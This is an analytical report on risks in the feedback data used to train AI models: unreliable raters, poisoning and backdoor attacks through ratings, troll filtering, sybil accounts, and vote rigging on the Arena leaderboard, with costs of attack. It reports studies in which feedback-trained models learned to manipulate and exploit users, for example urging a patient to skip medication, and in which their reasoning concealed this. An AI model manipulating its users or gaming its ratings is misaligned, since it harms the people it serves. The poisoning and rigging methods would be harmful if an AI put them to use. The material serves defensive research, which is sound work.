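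The same study compares the experts' agreement with a kappa of 0.71 for GPT-4. That figure measures how consistently GPT-4 answered four wordings of one task, so a model that always made the same mistake would score 1. Four different language models agreed with one another less, with a kappa of 0.52. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that language models agreed with one another more than their students did, and suggested that this may reflect a shared bias and a lack of diversity.

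Working conditions could push raters' errors in the same direction too. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that people who label distressing material for long periods may begin to prefer different answers, such as more emotionally validating ones. Checks based on agreement would not remove this effect if the whole team worked under the same strain. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data. If the hypothesis is right, the risk would be greater for a dedicated team under one employer than for workers on an open platform, who share fewer working conditions.

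### What does narrowing the pool cost?

Removing unreliable raters can change the verdict as well as reduce the noise. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes weighting raters by their self-consistency, gives an example from the PluriHarms dataset. In that dataset, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

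Some of the raters' scores were unstable. The dataset includes a few pairs of requests that ask for the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the time a rater's two scores for such a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

To measure inconsistency over the whole dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected in a random selection of that rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 means the rater gave similar scores to requests within that theme. A ratio near 1 means knowing the theme doesn't help predict the rater's score.

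The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. The researchers simulated panels of five and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. A firm that screened raters by this measure would therefore train a stricter model, even if it meant only to remove careless work.

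The 18.6% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests in PluriHarms (11%), and panels drawn only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The share comes to nearly 19% only if the two counts are added together. The effect of removing inconsistent raters may therefore be closer to 11% of requests than 18.6%, which would still be a considerable change.

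It is also unclear whether the stricter verdicts are better. A theme like privacy contains both mild and serious requests. A rater who tells them apart will give more varied scores than one who condemns every privacy request, and so may look less consistent. Screening by this ratio could therefore remove discerning raters along with careless ones. Asking a rater the same question twice is a fairer test, because differences between requests can't explain a changed answer. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering by their measures improves a reward model.

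Their results are also evidence against relying on a single entrance test. Age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, and the raters did not divide into a good group and a bad one. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between individual raters account for only about 11% of the unexplained variation in inconsistency, and differences between themes for about half. The same person can be consistent on one theme and inconsistent on another. Clearer questions on the difficult themes might therefore improve consistency more than stricter selection of raters.

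A firm could check raters' consistency throughout a project by repeating questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and say that estimating one person's consistency takes 15 to 20 repeats. In their example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

Vetting by skill or education can unintentionally make a pool less representative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Santy and colleagues, who found that datasets and models for language tasks align more closely with the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Requiring a degree or English as a first language would probably strengthen this tendency. The CrowdRAG-25 rules excluded everyone outside the English-speaking countries, which is reasonable for judging whether an English text reads smoothly but would be hard to defend for judging which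 jokes are offensive.

Screening raters by their agreement with experts can also tilt a pool politically. In Allen and colleagues' study, people who reasoned more carefully, knew more about politics, or preferred the Democratic Party agreed more with the fact-checkers. Keeping only the laypeople who agreed most with the fact-checkers would have produced a better-informed pool with more Democrats. Allen and colleagues avoided this by balancing the two parties within each group. Balancing is a form of vetting, since the platform has to know which party each rater prefers, but it selects for the composition of the group instead of the quality of each member.

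The loss of representativeness matters more for some questions than for others. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes how DeepMind in 2022 asked its raters whether an answer broke specific rules, such as a ban on financial advice. That is close to a factual question, so a trained rater who knows the rule well can answer it for everyone. But an expert has no obvious claim to speak for others on whether the rule is a good one or which of two permitted answers is kinder.

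### Do raters remember what they chose?

Some problems affect vetted and open raters alike. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone changes their recorded preference. He recruited 50 fluent English speakers on Prolific, each with an approval rate of at least 95%, and asked each to choose between the AI answers in 20 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer and presented it as the participant's choice.

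Participants failed to point out 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. In one case, a participant chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which confused Lucifer with a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information". Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94% for the share of missed swaps. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the 200 cases came from only 50 people.

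The explanations suggest that people remembered their choices at least in part. Only 21% of the explanations drew on the content of the swapped-in answer, while 34.5% described the answer the participant had chosen and 35.5% were too vague to match to either. In a questionnaire afterwards, some participants described the swap although they had said nothing at the time. They may have suspected a technical fault or not thought it their place to complain.

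The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were careless, since the swap came after each choice. The swap was also harder to notice because the second page showed only one answer, without its label, so participants couldn't compare the two. Many labelling tools keep both answers on the screen. Wu acknowledges these limits and notes that the share of missed swaps may differ in real labelling work and among professional annotators.

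The main implication for vetting is that a rater's confirmation is weak evidence that a label is correct. If a firm audits its data by showing raters their recorded choices and asking whether they stand by them, the raters may agree even when a software fault or a dishonest employee has reversed the label. Written explanations are not much better evidence, because those given for missed swaps were no different in length or timing from genuine ones. It would be safer to show both answers again, in a new order and without the recorded choice, and to keep a log of labels that nobody can alter unnoticed. A high approval rate gave little protection here, and checking identity or credentials would not obviously have helped.

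Wu's participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, less than the figure of about 63% for Anthropic's own researchers. Such low agreement makes it hard to judge individual raters by comparing them with existing labels.

A smaller pool also gives each member more influence. If raters split the work evenly, each supplies 0.1% of the labels in a pool of 1,000 and 2.5% in a pool of 40. Good vetting should make a dishonest rater less likely to get in, but one who gets into the smaller pool can supply 25 times as many false labels.

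## How much can a few dishonest raters change a trained model?

A few dishonest raters can teach a model a false claim or a bad habit on a narrow subject, but they would struggle to make it worse at everything. Most of the evidence on this kind of attack, called feedback poisoning, comes from experiments on small models, and the results depend heavily on what the attacker can do. The most powerful attackers write training examples themselves. Others can only change labels on existing examples, and an ordinary chatbot user can only type prompts and rate the answers.

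### Attackers who can write or change the training data

The early experiments gave the attacker the most power. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes an otherwise well-behaved model comply with harmful requests. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024) added poisoned comparisons to a model's preference data. *PoisonBench* (2024) then provided a standard test of such attacks. In one task, the attacker tries to make a model insert particular content, and in another, to make it less well aligned.

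An attacker who can't add examples may still be able to change labels. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied how few labels an attacker must flip to steer a model to a chosen target. They used direct preference optimisation and a simplified model in which the log-odds of one answer over another are a weighted sum of the answers' features. Each flipped label then shifts the training by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. The attack works if the shifts add up to the amount needed to hold the model at the target.

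In tests on a public preference dataset, the attacker flipped 7 of 50 labels in one case and 10 of 401 in another. Ten of 401 is about 2.5%, the share one rater would label in a pool of 40 if the work were split evenly. In the 50-label test, the attacked model's choices were about 19 times as far from an honestly trained model's choices as from the attacker's target. Finding which labels to flip took less than a second.

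These tests favoured the attacker. Yang and colleagues built each target by first picking the labels to flip, so they knew that a successful attack existed. A real attacker who starts with a target might find that no feasible set of flips reaches it. The attacker must also see the whole dataset and know how the developer will train on it. An insider or a labelling firm might have that access, but a rater normally sees one task at a time.

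### Attackers who can only prompt and vote

Chatbot users have much less access, but Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that it could be enough to change a small model. In earlier work, the attacker typically controlled both the question and the answer. Here the attacker writes prompts and clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, but the model writes every answer, so the attacker has to get the model to produce the desired text before rewarding it.

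The researchers simulated this feedback and used it to train Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Of the 2,000 rated examples in the training set, 200 (10%) were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users' ratings. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), can learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single responses, so it doesn't need comparisons between pairs.

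Some of the poisoned ratings endorsed statements about things the researchers had invented, such as the wag, supposedly an animal from the African jungle. When the model had to choose between its original kind of answer and the false one, it chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51–65% of the time afterwards. A model choosing at random would pick the false answer 50% of the time, so the attacked model had stopped rejecting the claim but didn't reliably endorse it.

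For comparison, Hillel and colleagues also put false examples directly into the training data, where they again made up 10% of 2,000 examples. The model then chose the false answer 97% of the time. Limiting the attacker to prompts and votes weakened the attack considerably but didn't stop it.

The paper's 2026 version keeps these figures and adds a harder test, in which the model answers an open question without seeing any options. False facts appeared in only 16% of answers, even when 5,000 of the 10,000 training examples were poisoned. When false examples were written directly into the data, the figure was 93%. The open-question test is closer to normal use, since people rarely ask a chatbot to pick between two prepared statements. The increase from 5% to 51–65% therefore probably overstates how often users would encounter the false claim.

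Insecure programming habits were easier to teach and appeared in 60% of the answers to open coding requests. They may also be more dangerous, because a user who asks for working code may not notice a security flaw in it. The researchers also taught the model fake financial news and report that the attack works with direct preference optimisation as well as KTO. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the attack.

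An attacker spending half a minute on each rating could produce 200 in an hour and 40 minutes. But 200 ratings are 10% of the data only because the training set was tiny. They would be 0.02% of the million examples that Meta assembled for its experiment with Love reactions.

It is unclear how much this dilution would help. Hillel and colleagues write that a few hundred poisoned examples had measurable effects even among far larger amounts of honest feedback. They also cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the number of malicious examples in a training corpus matters more than their share. If that holds for users' ratings, adding honest feedback gives weak protection. But Hillel and colleagues tested only two factual prompts, four headlines and one kind of code vulnerability, and nobody has published a similar test on a commercial chatbot's training data.

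A real laboratory would probably also filter the ratings. An account that submits hundreds of similar prompts and rewards the same unusual claim each time should be easy to spot. The laboratory could also limit how many ratings it accepts from each user, check highly rated factual claims against reliable sources, or combine users' ratings with other reward signals, as OpenAI and Meta have done. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that such filters may already block the attack. They got OpenAI's GPT-5 to produce the kind of text the attack needs, so that step is not limited to small models, but they could not retrain GPT-5 on the ratings.

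### Why scattered lies do less damage

Untargeted false labels have a much weaker effect. Wu, who tested whether people notice when someone swaps their recorded choices, also measured how much random swapping a reward model can tolerate. He took 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 10% to 50% of them, and trained reward models on the altered data. He measured the average gap between the scores these models gave to the preferred and rejected answers in 8,552 test comparisons with unswapped labels.

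The gap halved when 16% of the labels were false for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were false for one with two billion. If 40 raters each supplied the same number of labels, it would take about 7 raters reversing every label to reach the first level and about 13 to reach the second.

Accuracy, the usual measure, is the share of test comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, and it showed little of the damage. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, although the answer it scored higher changed in 11% of the comparisons. Almost as many of these changes must have been from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Accuracy was still above 61% with 30% of labels swapped, and it fell to chance only at 50%.

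The Bradley-Terry formula explains why. Suppose that 69% of honest raters prefer answer A, which gives a score gap of 0.80. Random swaps pull the recorded share towards 50%:

| Labels swapped at random | Recorded preference for A | Score gap | Higher-scoring answer |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0% | 69% | 0.80 | A |
| 10% | 65% | 0.63 | A |
| 30% | 58% | 0.31 | A |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | Neither |

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and A stays ahead until half the labels are false. The gap in scores shrinks much sooner, and in this example it halves when 24% of the labels are false, which falls between Wu's two results.

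If false labels shrank every gap between the reward model's scores by the same proportion, a developer could restore the original effect by weakening the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so halving the gaps doesn't make the final model half as good. In practice, though, the damage is uneven. The correlation between the reward model's scores and answer length rose as Wu swapped more labels, from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were false.

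He also used each corrupted reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers, then scored the picks with the uncorrupted model. The picks improved less on a random choice as he swapped more labels, and at 50% they were no better than random. But every corrupted model gave its picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady progress.

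Corruption on this scale has gone unnoticed for months. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, the source of the honest ratings in *LLM Hypnosis*. Correcting the bug changed which answer counted as preferred in nearly half of all examples, yet it was found only when someone inspected the data by hand months after release. Statistical tests can detect random swapping of even 10% of the labels, but the developer has to train several reward models or have a set of labels known to be clean.

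Targeted attacks need far fewer labels because the attacker can choose a subject on which there is little honest feedback. Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 comparisons, 1,000 of them about one medicine. A dishonest rater who supplies 2.5% of the labels, on tasks the firm assigns at random, will judge only about 25 of the 1,000, and the honest raters will easily outvote them. But a chatbot user can choose what to ask about, and an attacker who submits 200 ratings about an invented animal may be the only person rating that subject. Random assignment therefore gives some protection that thumbs ratings lack. Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers were closer to chatbot users in this respect because they held open-ended conversations.

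Targeted false labels also reinforce one another, as a result from Yang and colleagues shows. If no flipped label shifts the training by more than $B$, and the directions of any two shifts have a similarity of at most $\mu$ (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then $K$ flips cannot produce a total shift larger than

$$B\sqrt{K + \mu K(K-1)}$$

With $B$ equal to 1, a hundred flips produce a shift of at most 10 if their directions are unrelated, and at most 100 if they all point the same way. An attacker who wants a specific change can pick labels that point towards it, whereas a rater who lies at random mostly adds noise. The formula also implies that a varied dataset is harder to attack.

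Souly and colleagues found that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. But according to Yang and colleagues, Nika and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker who adds false comparisons to reach a target needs a number proportional to the size of the dataset. The local majority may also explain this apparent conflict. A larger dataset contains more honest labels for the attacker to overcome if the target concerns common subjects, but the extra honest data may contain nothing that contradicts the attack if the target concerns something nobody else mentions.

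Which comparisons are falsified matters even when the false labels don't target a particular subject. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gaps, the smaller reward model's preference reversed on 40% of the test comparisons, nearly as many as after swapping half of all labels at random. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps reversed only 23%. This is surprising because a single false label changes the scores most when the reward model strongly favors the other answer. Wu suggests that close comparisons account for a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation. If the result holds more widely, auditors will have trouble spotting these false labels, because they look like the ordinary disagreements honest raters have about close comparisons.

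### Filtering out the trolls

A developer can look for individual false labels or for people who supply many of them. Ju, Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches at Meta in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using about ten labels from each simulated user. Half the users were helpers who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls.

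Their filters used the labels to check one another. The researchers trained a model on part of the data and compared its predictions with the labels in the rest. One filter removed every label that disagreed with the prediction. Another first removed all labels from any user who disagreed too often, then removed the remaining suspicious labels one by one. The table shows the classifier's error rate on clean test messages:

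| Users | No filter | Filter by label | Filter by user and label | All troll data removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Half reverse most of their labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Half mark nearly everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Half submit only subtly unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Looking at each user's whole record clearly helped against the first two kinds of troll, because eight odd labels out of ten are unlikely to be honest mistakes. Removing users without checking their remaining labels was less effective, because it missed some trolls and discarded the correct labels of others. With trolls who reversed most of their labels, this method gave an error rate of 23%. The combined filter caught 83% of those trolls' examples, but nearly half of what it removed came from elsewhere. When there were no trolls, it raised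 the error rate slightly.

The last row is the most worrying, because none of the six filters Ju and colleagues tried against these users, whom they call "gaslight trolls", improved on ordinary training. They suggest that part of the problem was the lack of any correctly labelled examples of such messages. Without those examples, a filter that learns from the other labels has no evidence that the trolls' labels are wrong. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* exploits the same gap by rating answers on a subject nobody else has rated. TriTrust-PBRL's learned trust values would presumably share this weakness, since they also depend on honest labels for the same kind of material.

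These experiments used only 200 training messages, and half the users were trolls, surely more than most services have. But Ju and colleagues also tested the idea on 527 messages from people who had talked to BlenderBot 3, a public Meta chatbot. Scoring each message together with the user's other messages identified poor or troll-like ones better than scoring it alone. Crowdworkers had judged 31% of the human messages in this data to be poor, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate, but most of these people may not have been trying to corrupt the training. Filtering by user loses its advantage, though, if a troll spreads the false labels over many accounts.

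Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose removing the comparisons whose labels could do the most harm if false, without trying to identify liars. For their simplified model, a developer can calculate the possible harm before training, because it depends on how much the two answers differ and not on which one the rater chose. The developer guesses the largest number of labels an attacker could have flipped and removes that many comparisons, starting with the most influential. A gentler version keeps those comparisons but gives them less weight.

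Removal helped most when the attacker had concentrated on influential comparisons, but it always discards honest labels on those comparisons too. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on the combined damage from the attack and the lost data, but this does not prove that removal is better than ordinary training. In its simplest form, the limit is no lower than the one for ordinary training, because the allowance for lost data includes the full effect of the removed labels. Most of the tests used the simplified model, and those on small, more realistic models were only preliminary, so it is too early to know whether the method would protect a large language model.

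### When the model exploits its raters

A few people's ratings can teach a model to behave badly towards them, even if no rater is dishonest. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, 2% of simulated users rewarded manipulation. In each round, the model talked to users, and the researchers then used KTO to train it on the conversations with the best and worst ratings. Small differences in the ratings could build up over the rounds, because each new version of the model produced more of the behaviour that had earned approval.

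The results went well beyond flattery. One trained model encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of anti-rejection medication and congratulated the patient afterwards. Another agreed with a user that political violence was necessary and praised Stalin. When a booking tool failed, a model sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip, which avoided a bad rating for the failure.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed standard safety examples into the training data, which barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on safety tests, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was solved. They also used another language model to filter out problematic conversations before training. This worked somewhat better, but sometimes the trained model learned subtler manipulation that the filter didn't catch. The manipulative models often scored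 no worse than the originals on existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The researchers also let the models write out hidden reasoning before answering. Some of this reasoning looked like deliberate strategy, but more often the models produced distorted justifications for whatever training had rewarded. Reading a model's reasoning may therefore not reveal that the model is exploiting someone.

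Williams and colleagues list several reasons why real users might reward harmful answers. Some people like having their views confirmed, and some rate an answer before its consequences appear. Others may reward harmful behaviour on purpose, and the model could then learn to behave that way only with people whose conversations resemble theirs. A filter that looks at each user's record might remove all these ratings, but it would treat a vulnerable person who sincerely liked bad advice as a troll.

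## Can one person vote as many?

Judging each user's whole record, as Ju and colleagues did at Meta, works only if different accounts belong to different people. A sybil attacker breaks that condition by running many accounts. Douceur described the problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) for peer-to-peer networks, which give the same job to several computers in case one is hostile. Repeating the job gives no protection if one attacker runs them all. Collecting five labels per question fails in the same way if one person controls all five accounts.

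A platform can't tell from accounts alone whether they belong to different people. To find out, it can rely on an authority that already distinguishes people, such as a government that issues identity cards. It can also test the accounts itself or let existing members vouch for new ones. Douceur proved that testing and vouching both fail without such an authority, except under unrealistic conditions.

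A test shows that two accounts belong to different people only if no single person could pass it for both. But honest people with little spare time or an old computer must be able to pass too, so anyone with ten times their resources can pass it for ten accounts. And unless everyone takes the test at the same time, an attacker can pass it for one account after another, without limit. A labelling firm's entrance exam has this weakness, so one person can open any number of accounts by doing some work for each.

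Vouching is no safer. If a platform admits anyone whom three members vouch for, three dishonest members can bring in as many fake accounts as they like. Even a lone attacker with the resources for only one account can create several if members check newcomers at different times. If there are 1,000 honest members and five must vouch for each newcomer, the attacker could satisfy a different group of five each time and end up with 200 accounts.

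Platforms often rely on an outside authority without saying so. A site that asks for a phone number relies on phone companies to make numbers scarce, and one that accepts logins from an email provider relies on that provider's limits on accounts. Douceur warned that a seemingly unrelated change by the authority can remove this protection.

### Discarding a bad reputation

New accounts also let people escape the consequences of what they did with old ones. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses this with a repeated game. In each round, players meet a random partner and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If players can't change their names, everyone can keep cooperating, because others will punish a cheater in the next round. If players can change names freely,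 a cheater can take the 2 points and return as a newcomer whom everyone trusts.

Established players can prevent this by treating newcomers badly for a while. If they cheat every newcomer, someone who returns under a new name gets −1 in the next round instead of 1. Cheating then gains 1 point but loses 2, so anyone who expects to stay is better off not cheating. Honest newcomers are treated just as badly, though. Friedman and Resnick proved that if a few players are malicious or make mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than this.

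Rating platforms face the same choice about how much weight to give newcomers. If new raters start with full weight, a ban achieves little because banned raters can rejoin with as much influence as before. Former Scale AI contractors said that some of the spammers the company removed came back. Giving new raters almost no weight means the platform ignores their good judgements until it has seen enough of them.

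An entry fee would let a platform trust newcomers immediately. Friedman and Resnick prefer a fee to a long registration process because somebody receives the money, whereas the time is lost. But a fee excludes people who can't afford it. A developer that wanted feedback from many countries would lose far more raters in poor countries than in rich ones.

### Rules that limit what fake accounts can do

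Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation rule can resist fake accounts. Traupman explains that a rule is symmetric if reputations stay the same when the accounts swap labels, so a score depends only on the pattern of who rated whom. If Alice has the best reputation among 1,000 users, an attacker can copy the pattern by creating 1,000 accounts that rate one another exactly as the real users do. The account in Alice's position will then get the same score as Alice.

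The basic Dawid-Skene method is symmetric in this sense because it uses no information about raters except their labels, so a group of accounts with identical answers can control its estimates.

An asymmetric rule starts from accounts the platform already trusts, such as those of its staff. Reputation spreads from these accounts, so fake accounts gain nothing by praising one another unless a trusted account has endorsed one of them. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues credit Cheng and Friedman with showing that some rules of this kind are sybil-proof. Gold questions similarly compare raters' answers with ones the platform already trusts.

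The influence limiter caps the damage directly. Resnick and Sami introduced it in 2007 for services that recommend films, books or articles, and summarised it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008). Suppose a service predicts that Tara will give a film 3 stars, and another user's rating moves the prediction to 4. If Tara later gives the film 5 stars, the rating has reduced the error from 2 stars to 1, and the other user earns credit. If she gives it 2 stars, the rating has raised the error from 1 star to 2, and the other user loses credit.

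The service limits how far each user's next rating can move a prediction, so that the damage it could do never exceeds the user's credit plus a small starting allowance of $c/n$. $c$ is the total damage the service will tolerate, and $n$ is the number of fake accounts it wants to withstand. If $c$ is 10 stars of error and $n$ is 1,000, each new account can do at most 0.01 stars of net damage. Someone who builds up credit by rating honestly can use it to submit false ratings, but will have done almost as much good as harm by the time the credit runs out.

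Honest newcomers get the same tiny allowance, so the service ignores most of what they contribute at first. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each of them grows at most in proportion to $\log(n/c)$. Preparing for a million fake accounts instead of 1,000 therefore makes this limit only 2.5 times as large. They also proved that any rule offering the same protection must, in the worst case, discard information on this scale, because it takes many ratings to distinguish a knowledgeable newcomer from one who guesses. No useful recommender can therefore withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts.

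Applying the method to AI feedback would be difficult. The service learns whether a rating helped when Tara rates the film herself, but a chatbot company usually has no later rating to check a thumbs-up against. The company could ask trusted experts to judge a sample of the same answers, but that would be expensive. The method also treats all errors alike, so a rater could earn credit on harmless questions and use it on a dangerous one. Resnick and Sami also acknowledge that they count only a rating's immediate effect, though a false rating might mislead later predictions too.

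Many working systems have no such guarantee. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, compared the field to cryptography before cryptography had formal proofs. He wrote that many systems relied on secret algorithms, low stakes, or outside information about malicious users for protection.

### Simulated attacks on Arena

Arena's public leaderboard is the best-studied target for sybil attacks in AI. A high rank is good publicity for a model. Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so a visitor who wants to favour one model must first recognise its writing.

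Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, collected answers from 22 models to the same questions and trained a simple classifier on the words each model used. For most models, it could tell that model's answers from the others' about 95% of the time. The team, which included some of Arena's developers, tested the attack on an offline copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes.

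An attacker in these simulations asks a question and votes for the target, or against it, only when the classifier finds the target in the pair. The researchers call every question an interaction, whether or not a vote follows. They calculated how many of each it took to move the five leading models of the time, which are now long outdated:

| Model | Move | Real votes for or against it | Attacker's votes | Attacker's interactions |
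|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1st to 2nd | 14,514 | 557 | 35,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2nd to 3rd | 20,071 | 454 | 29,000 |
| GPT-4o | 3rd to 2nd | 77,509 | 903 | 60,000 |
| GPT-4o | 3rd to 4th | 77,509 | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4th to 3rd | 19,307 | 1,236 | 24,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4th to 5th | 19,307 | 163 | 10,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |

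Six of the eight moves took fewer than 1,000 votes. According to the paper's text, all one-place moves did, which is inconsistent with its own figures. The 24,000 interactions for GPT-4o mini also look too low. If pairs are drawn evenly from the 129 models on the leaderboard, each model appears in about 1.6% of them, so 24,000 interactions would give only about 370 chances to vote for GPT-4o mini.

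A rough calculation shows why so few votes are enough. If Gemini had won 55% of its 20,071 battles, another 696 wins would raise its share to 56.5%. That would add about 11 points to its Arena score, assuming all its opponents were equally strong, and put it first if the leader were ahead by less than that. The same 696 votes would have much less effect on a model with 77,509 battles.

Models near the bottom of the table had fewer votes and were easier to move. Lifting the lowest-ranked model in the test by four places took 381 votes, while lifting the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127. New models may be especially vulnerable, because they begin with few votes and Arena tends to show them more often. Their first ranking probably also gets the most attention.

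The simulations may undercount the votes an attacker would cast. In 45,000 interactions, the target appears about 700 times, but a classifier with a 5% false-alarm rate would also flag about 2,200 pairs that don't include it. The published vote counts seem to leave out these false alarms. A real attacker might therefore cast closer to 2,900 votes, most of which would not help.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can raise a target model's rank by voting on battles between other models. This works because the Bradley-Terry formula fits all the scores together. For instance, a defeat for the model just above the target may let the target overtake it. Attackers who voted on every pair raised the target about ten places with 20,000 votes, while those who voted only on the target's own battles raised it about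 four. Attackers still raised the target five or six places when it never appeared in a battle.

Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, so their 20,000 votes correspond to 20,000 interactions in the other study. Their main tests used older, mostly small models in the lower half of the table, so the results don't show that an attacker could gain ten places near the top. They mention needing only "hundreds of" votes in their abstract, but their main experiments use many thousands. In a more realistic test, the attacker had to identify 25 models from their answers, and the two versions of the method gained five and three places on average. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the target who voted only on battles involving the target gained slightly less than two places.

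### What would an attack cost?

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack would cost at most $440 if Arena had no defences. That would pay for the answers needed to train the classifier, about $2.20 for each of 200 questions. A single account could do the rest automatically at almost no cost. With defences, the total is

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

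where $N$ is the number of actions the attack needs, $m$ the number each account can perform before the platform stops it, $c_{\text{account}}$ the price of an account, $c_{\text{action}}$ the price of an action and $c_{\text{detector}}$ the cost of the classifier. The brackets around $N/m$ mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts.

Moving Gemini from second to first took 45,000 interactions. If Arena allowed 100 per account, the attacker would need 450 accounts. These would cost $450 at an assumed price of $1 each, or $22,500 at $50 each. The classifier adds up to $440. A stricter limit multiplies the cost of the accounts:

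| Interactions allowed per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $50 each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 450 | $450 | $22,500 |
| 10 | 4,500 | $4,500 | $225,000 |

The upper price is plausible, since the sellers AlgorithmWatch met asked $25 and $70 for labelling accounts. But even $22,500 is a small sum for a company that would benefit from its model reaching first place. A platform therefore needs both to make accounts hard to get and to strictly limit what each one can do.

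### Logins and rate limits

Requiring a login raises an attacker's costs, since each account needs a separate email address, phone number or social media profile. Honest visitors usually have one of these already. The added cost depends on which of them the platform accepts, because a new email address may cost almost nothing and a phone number more. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues warn that requiring a login may also change how people use Arena, which would change what the ranking measures.

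Rate limits reduce what each account can do, but an attacker can get around a daily limit by spreading the attack over more days. With a limit of 100 interactions a day per account, an attacker with 45 accounts could finish the Gemini attack in ten days. Only a limit on each account's total influence would keep the number of accounts needed at 450. Such a limit would affect few visitors, since the 477,322 people in the voting data had cast an average of 3.5 votes each. But it would discard many votes from enthusiasts, who may be among the more careful judges.

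The same limit could protect chatbot training. If a developer counted no more than ten ratings per user, an attacker would need 20 accounts to submit the 200 poisoned ratings that Hillel and colleagues used. At $50 each, the accounts would cost $1,000, which would deter a prankster but probably not a company or a government.

Platforms can also make each interaction more expensive for the attacker. If good bot detection forced the attacker to hire people, 45,000 interactions at half a minute each would take 375 hours and cost $5,625 at $15 an hour. CAPTCHAs add much less because attackers can pay services to solve them. At an assumed $2 per thousand, solving one for every interaction would cost $90.

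Yangsibo Huang and colleagues also suggest ignoring or discounting votes on questions that have been used before. Their classifier must be trained separately for each question at $2.20 each, so 45,000 new questions would cost an attacker $99,000. That estimate now looks too high, because Min and colleagues trained one classifier for all questions. It correctly identified 161 of 180 answers collected from Arena with questions outside its training data. An attacker with such a classifier could use new questions at little extra cost.

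### Looking for unusual voting

A platform can also compare each user's votes with those of ordinary visitors. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues calculate how probable a user's votes would be if the user were honest, then simulate many honest users to see how often votes that improbable occur by chance. They flag anyone whose votes are in the least probable 1%, which will include about 1% of honest users, or some 4,800 of the visitors in the voting data.

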